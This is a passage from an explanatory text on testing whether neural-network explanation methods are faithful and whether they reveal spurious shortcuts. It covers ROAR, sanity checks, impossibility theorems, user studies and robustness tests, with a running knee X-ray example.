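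Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are faithful. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed on the tabular data, but SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, so the two are likely to share the same weaknesses.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers to see how they resolved disagreements between the two. Participants saw serious disagreement in 68% of their responses. When one of the explanations came from Kernel SHAP, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Choosing better requires a way to test an explanation against the model.

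### Deleting the top-ranked features

One way to test an explanation is to delete the features it ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. But deletion also produces images unlike any the model has seen, which can also lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly labelled 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to about 0.5%. A new network that they trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

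They therefore built retraining into their test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times to average out chance.
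4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and an edge-detecting filter, neither of which depends on the model. Across three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than the random ranking and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than the random ranking.

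A weakness of this test is that the retrained network isn't the one the explanation describes. Suppose the knee network relies on the tag and a faithful heat map highlights it. If the engineer deletes the tag from every image and retrains, the new network may learn another cue to the hospital, and Zech and colleagues found that such cues are spread across most of a chest X-ray. Accuracy would stay high, and the faithful heat map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and propose testing several levels of deletion to look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears.

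Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they presented in revised form in 2026, found that a method can get a better score without becoming more faithful. They blurred the heat maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. In symbols,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the original map, Ã is the blurred one, X is the image, and Z is the model and explanation method. Each side is the amount of information the map carries about Z once X is known. Yet blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different smoothing filter improved it in 74, and the results were similar for a newer variant of the test.

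A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. An input consists of two random bits, and the correct label is a copy of the first. A faithful explanation gives the higher rank to whichever bit the model relies on. A rule that always gives the higher rank to the first bit doesn't depend on the model, but deleting the bit it ranks higher always removes the only information about the label, so the rule gets the better score.

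The shape of the deleted area has a similar effect with photographs. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any explanation. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its score level with those of two better-scoring methods.

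This casts some doubt on the two methods that did well in 2018, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to delete whole objects. The poor results for plain gradients are harder to dismiss, because plain gradients did worse than randomly scattered pixels, which do not benefit from blurriness.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this without having to judge which pixels matter. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heat maps for the same image before and after. In another version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally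 trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights became random. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A person could still make out the bird in the heat map after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, a change that someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss.

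Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the choice of task. One of the 2018 tasks was to recognise handwritten digits in pictures that contain nothing else. Even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, so a trained and a random network can have similar maps that are both correct. Yona and Greenfeld instead trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, the guided backpropagation map for an intact digit was clearly different from the random network's map. They conclude that guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass a fair version of the test, which makes the test too weak to show which method is better.

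Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with both the scoring and the randomisation. A map of pure random noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the earlier map, and gradient maps may pass partly because they are noisy. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation, making the two maps somewhat similar.

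Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred copies and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients here, the reverse of its result on the randomisation test. But they didn't retrain the network, and Hooker and colleagues had shown that this can mislead, using artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they deleted the uninformative features first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. It therefore remains unclear whether guided backpropagation is faithful. The randomisation test can, with little computation, flag a method whose maps barely depend on the model, but only on tasks where a trained and an untrained network should differ.

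### Planting a known rule

These tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary network. A tester can get around this by designing a task that a network can solve in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. A correct map highlights the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The maps they show from plain gradients and guided backpropagation do this.

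They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by whichever photograph belonged to a particular group of five classes. Both methods gave positive scores only to the relevant photograph, whereas the maps for a network without this training highlighted both photographs.

The main doubt is whether a method that finds a planted rule can also find rules that a network learns by itself. A separate object in a picture is easy to highlight, while a real network may combine dozens of faint cues. An accurate network must also use the planted shape somehow, but the tester doesn't know whether it uses the outline, the area or one corner, so the test can't be used to check the details of a map. Even so, planting is the only one of these tests in which the tester knows in advance something the network must rely on, and auditors of language models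 use the same approach when they train a model to have a known fault.

### Predicting the output on edited inputs

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed an early form of this test in 2017, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe. People see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to guess the output. An explanation can easily pass this test without helping, because anyone who can read a knee X-ray will often guess "arthritis" without it. In counterfactual simulatability, the tester edits the input and asks people to predict the new output. A comparison group makes the same predictions without seeing the explanation.

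The two toy models from earlier have identical Shapley values for an X-ray with both a lesion and a tag. These values are correct, but they fail the test because readers who see them can only guess what each model will do when someone erases the tag. Readers can predict this from the counterfactual explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using people's performance as a measure of faithfulness at all. They imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps, reject the others and make better decisions, although the maps have nothing to do with how the model works. Using edited inputs avoids much of this problem, because the explanation belongs to the original input and can't easily reveal the answer for the edited one. The result still depends on which edits the tester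 chooses, since an explanation that omits the tag can pass if nobody erases the tag.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; published in the journal PNAS in 2024) studied this kind of prediction mathematically, with an ideal reader in place of a person. The reader sees the attribution for one input and must choose between two possibilities for how the output behaves when one feature changes by at most δ, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it doesn't change at all.

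The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The other property is linearity. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users often see this as a strength.

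The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie further than δ from that value. A black image usually meets this baseline requirement. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour within δ of the input, it includes models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size can do this.

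To see why these premises lead to trouble, suppose a network's output depends only on the brightness of the tag. The brightness is 0.5 in the X-ray and 0 in the baseline. By linearity and completeness, the tag's score must be the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Here are four networks that the engineer might have:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Tag's score |
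|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the tag changes slightly around the actual X-ray, A's output stays the same, B's rises and C's falls, yet the tag gets the same score in all three. B and D behave identically around the X-ray, but the tag gets a different score in each. This is possible because the score depends on what the network does at the baseline, far from the X-ray, and networks from a rich class of models can behave in any way there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

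So for any rule that uses only the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't have it. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, a sum of 1. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it.

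This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data than on the ones in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first analysed a family of curves too simple for the main theorem to apply. With certain baselines, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

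The tabular results are more worrying for practice, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, and people who read heat maps usually care about regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid this problem.

The theorem doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they aren't complete (that is, their scores needn't add up to the change from the baseline). It also doesn't cover counterfactuals, concept vectors, influence functions or the tools that describe a language model's activations, because these don't divide an output among input features. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are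 small enough, but the guarantee doesn't hold for larger changes. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models either, because they aren't rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way at the baseline.

### Asking a precise question of the model

The same paper has a constructive half. If the question is how the output changes when the input changes, a user can change the input and look. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature within a range of δ, Bilodeau and colleagues choose n random values in that range, run the model on each, and call it sensitive if any run shows a large enough change. They assume that the output can't change faster than some rate L. This rules out sudden spikes that random sampling would almost never hit. The procedure then never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a change of size ε is

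1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose L is 1 and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when one feature varies by up to 5%. Each run then has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark.

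A narrower question, such as whether the tag affects the output for one X-ray, can take much less work to answer. The engineer can erase the tag and run the network once more, without an attribution method, but has to avoid leaving a mark that the network also responds to.

### Faithful enough for a purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep proving that methods are unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough when the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but not when it answers questions.

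*The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post on AI assurance, describes a 2025 theorem by Shrisha Rao that makes the first part of this argument precise. If an explanation is simpler than the model, the two must disagree on some inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether those inputs occur in practice. For example, an explanation of a model that reads eye scans could be wrong only for combinations of measurements that no patient has.

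Researchers still disagree about how to respond to the gap between explanation and model. Afroogh and colleagues see it as a reason to stop relying on explanations to build users' trust, and would have experts verify the model's predictions instead. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field, are more hopeful. They argue that claims about a model's internal mechanisms need common standards, and propose a five-dimension framework for evaluating them. Song and colleagues' results suggest that any such framework should check its tests on explanations that carry no information about the model, since a test that gives these high scores can't be measuring faithfulness.

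A faithfulness measurement can also go out of date. *The Explainability Trilemma* warns that an explanation may stop matching the model when the inputs change, for example with a new group of patients or a new type of sensor. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines would need to retest both the network and its explanations.

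## Finding faults that nobody suspected

A faithful explanation can still leave a fault hidden if nobody computes it for the right input or recognises what it shows. In two popular examples, explanations did expose a fault in an image classifier. One classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them, and the other identified horses by a copyright tag. The researchers in the wolf case had planted the fault themselves, but those in the horse case came across it while measuring something else.

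### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then after seeing LIME explanations of the same photographs. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

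The people who chose the ten photographs knew about the fault, although the students didn't. The two errors were such good clues that 12 students thought of snow without seeing an explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues used a fault that they knew about but hadn't planted. Their classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity relied on words such as "Posting". It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but 57.3% accurate on a new collection of websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. People without machine-learning expertise compared explanations from the two versions side by side, and most picked the one that did better on the websites, even though it was less accurate on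 the held-out posts.

The horse classifier's fault was a surprise. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) studied how much image classifiers rely on the background. They compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. They expected the older model to use the background, because it processes each image as a whole, but they weren't looking for a tag. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

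The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision scores of 80.45% for the older model and 81.60% for the network. The network's heat map highlighted the horse, while the older model's highlighted the bottom-left corner of the photograph, where the researchers then found a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the model's answer changed to "horse".

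This discovery was easier than the hospital engineer's task would be, because the researchers had a second model to compare and were already asking whether the model used something other than the animal. The tag also usually appeared in the same part of the picture, so it stood out even in the average heat map for all horses.

Looking through thousands of heat maps isn't practical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the heat maps for a class to a common size, groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person. For the older model's horse class, it produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

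SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and the network had learned to recognise some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had listed aeroplanes among the classes for which the network relied least on the background (it is apparently the same network, since its scores in the two papers are identical for every class). This is the best evidence here that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspects, but it also shows how easily experts can miss one when they look at heat maps themselves.

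In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a spurious signal. It worked poorly on complex features and on datasets in which very few images broke the link between the signal and the label.

### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested more systematically whether explanation methods could reveal unsuspected faults. They trained networks with known faults and compared them with normal ones on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task, they added a spurious signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

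A network doesn't necessarily use a signal just because the signal is in its training data, so they measured each network's reliance on it with a spurious score:

score = P(the network predicts class j after the signal is added)

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. The probability covers only images that don't contain the signal and that the network doesn't already assign to class j. A score of 0.9 means that adding the signal changes the network's answer to class j for 90% of these images. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

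They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used this measure in three ways:

- **Known signal.** They gave the faulty network an image with the signal and compared its heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
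- **Unknown signal.** They gave a faulty and a normal network the same image without the signal. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's heat map looks normal.
- **False alarm.** They gave both networks an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal network's heat map looks like the faulty one's.

The table shows the range of average scores across the three tasks. It lists guided backpropagation separately because its results were often very different.

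| Measure | Signal | Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Unknown signal | Blur | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

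An engineer who suspects the tag and picks a tagged X-ray has a good chance of seeing the tag highlighted. The results for stripes were similar. The blur is much harder to confirm, even for someone who knows about it.

The false alarms are a serious problem for the engineer. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' heat maps with the ideal map of the tag. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76, slightly higher than the faulty networks' 0.71. A bright tag in one of these heat maps is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested watermarks and changes in lightness, concludes that explanations depend on how noticeable a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

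The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give no warning. But by their own scale, most of the tag scores mean that the faulty and normal networks' heat maps were only weakly similar. The engineer can't see this difference because they have only one network. The scores also don't separate the effect of the fault from ordinary differences between training runs, which can be large, as the comparison of electrocardiogram networks showed.

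Concept vectors gave clearer results. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the faulty networks' reliance on it and raised no false alarms. It didn't detect the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. An engineer who tests only the concepts a doctor would suggest could therefore miss the fault.

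Influence functions also worked only for a user who started from an image with the signal. A common check on their rankings is whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. The faulty networks did better on this check, probably because only one class had the signal, so a user could mistake the fault for a sign of quality.

A program can cut images into segments and test each kind of segment, so that nobody has to name concepts in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, one such method. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

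### Whether people noticed

Similarity scores can't show what a person would conclude from a heat map, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier's results and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

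| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led participants to reject the faulty model if they hadn't been told about the signals. Among those who had been told, only the participants using TCAV rejected it.

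The explanations did have some effect. Among people given no hint, those who saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4, and those who saw any of the explanations rated it 3. Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, these participants also rated the normal model one point higher than the faulty one. With influential training images they rated both models 3, so those images may only have made people more cautious in general. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital given a neutral recommendation could still decide to use the faulty model.

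Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. A team of specialists might do better, although the specialists who missed the aeroplane padding had years of experience with heat maps.

### A trained classifier in place of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about unknown signals even when people can't see it. They first criticised the similarity measures. In a test with made-up explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored nearly as high on the known-signal measure (0.965) as ideal heat maps (1.000). The scores also have different units for heat maps, concepts and training examples, so researchers can't compare them across these types of explanation.

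Their alternative replaces the human reader with a machine-learning classifier. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They labelled explanations from 70 networks of each kind as "faulty" or "normal", and trained the classifier to predict the label from the explanation. They then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so guessing would score about 50%.

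The reasoning behind the score comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

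The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of accuracy across these three signals for two collections of shapes. "Unrelated images" do not contain the signal and belong to classes that never had it in training, so a person would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
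|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The near-perfect results for integrated gradients on 3dshapes are remarkable. A spurious signal in one class evidently changed how the networks processed unrelated images, and the heat maps reflected that change.

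This doesn't contradict the 2022 user study, because the classifier had help that the study's participants lacked. It was trained on 70 networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect and 70 without it, while participants looked at a model without having seen labelled examples of faulty ones. The training data didn't mark where the signal was, but whoever built the training set knew about the fault. An engineer who could train 70 networks that rely on a hospital tag would already suspect the tag. To help her find a fault she didn't suspect, a classifier would have to learn from some faults and then recognise a different one, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test this.

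### Newer methods

Many recent methods still start from a fault that someone already suspects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, measures how well its method locates a known shortcut. It puts a patch on training images of one class, adds the same patch to test images of ships, and checks whether the explanation highlights the patch. *Mask of Truth* notes that techniques for detecting bias in medical imaging often require prior knowledge of the bias.

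*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) comes closer to an open search, because nobody has to suggest what to listen for. The method silences short pieces of a recording to find the ones that matter most to a classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those pieces, and another language model looks for concepts that recur in the descriptions for one class but not in those for the others. A concept goes to the human auditor only if at least three of the six models agree on it.

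They tested this on classifiers for five sounds, training each on clips in which the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. Four of the classifiers learned to use the second sound as a shortcut. The liquids classifier, for example, was trained on clips that also contained women's speech. Its average recall was 0.847 with the speech and 0.579 without it. The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts, reporting the concepts "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, birds with wind, it reported only "continuous sound". It didn't report a clock for the dog classifier, which was trained on clips containing clocks but hadn't learned to rely on them.

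These results are encouraging for finding unsuspected faults, but the conditions were favourable. The second sound was in every training clip of its class, and the researchers knew which concept would count as a success. An auditor without that knowledge would also have to deal with odd concepts. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the method produced "beep" and "explosion", the latter from a misidentified burst of applause.

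Other methods start from a model's mistakes. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes one that looks for internal concepts that would have to become stronger or weaker to correct a wrong answer. It needs ordinary class labels but no labels for the spurious signal. It recovered the known signal in two standard test collections, but on photographs of celebrities the concepts it found only partly matched the expected one, gender. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points, so the concepts did affect the model's predictions.

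A method that learns from mistakes needs data in which the shortcut fails. *CUBIC* (2025) points out that such methods can find only biases that the dataset explicitly represents, and proposes one that doesn't require misclassified examples. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, also uses examples that contradict the suspected cue. In the knee case, these would be healthy knees with a tag. If the network calls them arthritic more often than it does untagged knees, the tag remains a candidate for further testing. A hospital that puts its tag only on arthritic knees would have no such examples.

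*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses the lack of a comparison. It criticises most heat-map studies of shortcuts for examining images one at a time without a statistical test. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across the whole dataset, and tests whether the rankings differ between models. This could help an engineer decide whether a bright corner is unusual, if she can get suitable models to compare.

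### Why a clean explanation is weak evidence

A single heat map can expose a fault, but the fault may still exist even if a hundred heat maps show no sign of it. For example, a network can assess untagged knee images sensibly and still classify every tagged one as arthritic.

How many images the engineer needs to inspect depends on how common the trigger is. If a share p of all images contains it, the chance that n randomly chosen images include at least one is

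1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the images have a tag, as with the horses, ten images give an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one image in a hundred has a tag, ten images give less than a 10% chance, and the engineer would need 299 for a 95% chance. If the tag comes from a hospital that isn't in her sample, she won't find it however many images she checks from the others. Including some images from every hospital and scanner type would help more than choosing a larger number at random, but only if she has thought to group the images by whatever determines which ones have the tag.

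These figures are upper limits on her chance of finding the fault, because they assume she notices the trigger whenever it appears. If the trigger is a blurred background, the heat map might barely reflect the blur even when she is looking at the right image. If it is a tag, she may not be alarmed to see it highlighted, since the heat maps of normal networks often highlight it too.

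## Using explanations together with robustness tests

An explanation can suggest what causes an output, but a tester has to run the network on changed inputs to measure how much that cause matters. Jia and colleagues treat robustness and explainability as separate dimensions of safety, and define robustness as stable predictions, particularly when inputs vary slightly. Testers also make larger changes, and the kind of change determines which faults they can find.

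### Four ways to change the input

The easiest robustness test is to make small random changes to the input. The engineer brightens or blurs each knee X-ray, or adds noise to it, and checks whether the network stays accurate. This can expose a network that fails on slightly overexposed images, but it leaves the hospital tag in place, so a network that relies on the tag can pass. Developers also often train networks on images altered in the same ways, which makes a pass less informative.

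Worst-case testing searches for the most damaging change instead of picking changes at random. For an input x with correct answer y, the tester looks for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, while keeping δ within a size limit ε:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered inputs that cause errors are called adversarial examples, and people often can't distinguish them from the originals. Finding one proves that the network has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it has none. A tag changes a few pixels by a large amount, so if ε limits how much each pixel may change, the test can exclude tags. A network could then withstand every permitted change and still classify tagged knees as arthritic.

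Data from a new source differs from the original data in many ways, including some the tester hasn't thought of. If accuracy falls, the tester still has to find out which difference caused the drop. If accuracy holds, the network may still be using a shortcut that works at both sources.

A targeted edit changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. It gives the clearest evidence about that factor, but none about unedited factors.

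Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared three of these tests in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one type of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. They then checked whether two tests that take less work could have predicted the change in performance. One applied a standard alteration, such as blur or extra contrast. The other used a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if a different scanner had taken it.

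The networks performed worse after a scanner switch in one direction and better after a switch in the other. Tests on the redrawn images correctly showed whether each network's performance would fall or rise, while tests with the standard alterations underestimated the fall and missed the rise. The correlation with the real changes was 0.93 for the redrawn images and 0.30 for the best standard alteration. Some of that 0.93 probably comes from the gap between the two switch directions, because agreement on the rank order of the changes was lower, at 0.49 compared with 0.13. On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the redrawn images led to an underestimate of the drop for one scanner. The generative model also needed example images from the new scanner, but not their diagnoses.

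### From a suspicion to a permanent test

Explanations and targeted edits work well together because an explanation can suggest what to edit. The combined procedure has four steps:

1. **Suggest.** Use an explanation to identify a possible cause, such as a bright tag in the corner of a heat map.
2. **Edit.** Add the tag to some images and remove it from others, leaving the rest of each image alone. As a control, make an edit of the same size somewhere else.
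3. **Measure.** Run the network on many edited images and compare the change in its output with the change from the control edits.
4. **Keep.** If the tag matters, save the edited images and an acceptable limit on the change, and repeat the test whenever someone retrains the network or changes its data.

A negative result is stronger evidence when more images are tested. As in the search for a rare tag, the engineer needs to test about 300 randomly chosen images, and find no flips, to be 95% confident that the edit flips fewer than 1% of images.

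Her choice of images to edit also matters. The toy model that needs either a lesion or a tag and the one that needs both had the same Shapley values for an X-ray with both features. The table also includes a sound model that uses only the lesion.

| Model | Lesion and tag | Lesion, no tag | Tag, no lesion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
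| Uses only the lesion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the engineer is testing the first model and erases the tag from X-rays that also show a lesion. The output stays at 1, as it would for the sound model, so she may wrongly conclude that the tag doesn't matter. An X-ray with a tag and no lesion exposes the shortcut, because only the first model outputs 1 for it. She therefore needs to paste the tag onto healthy knees as well as erase it from arthritic ones.

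Real models combine features in less obvious ways. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP score for age rose with age, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing age can also change the SHAP scores of other features, which a plot of the age scores doesn't show. Günther and colleagues propose varying age for every patient in the group and plotting the largest and smallest changes in the prediction beside the SHAP scores. If those two changes are far apart, a doctor shouldn't use the SHAP plot to judge the effect of age.

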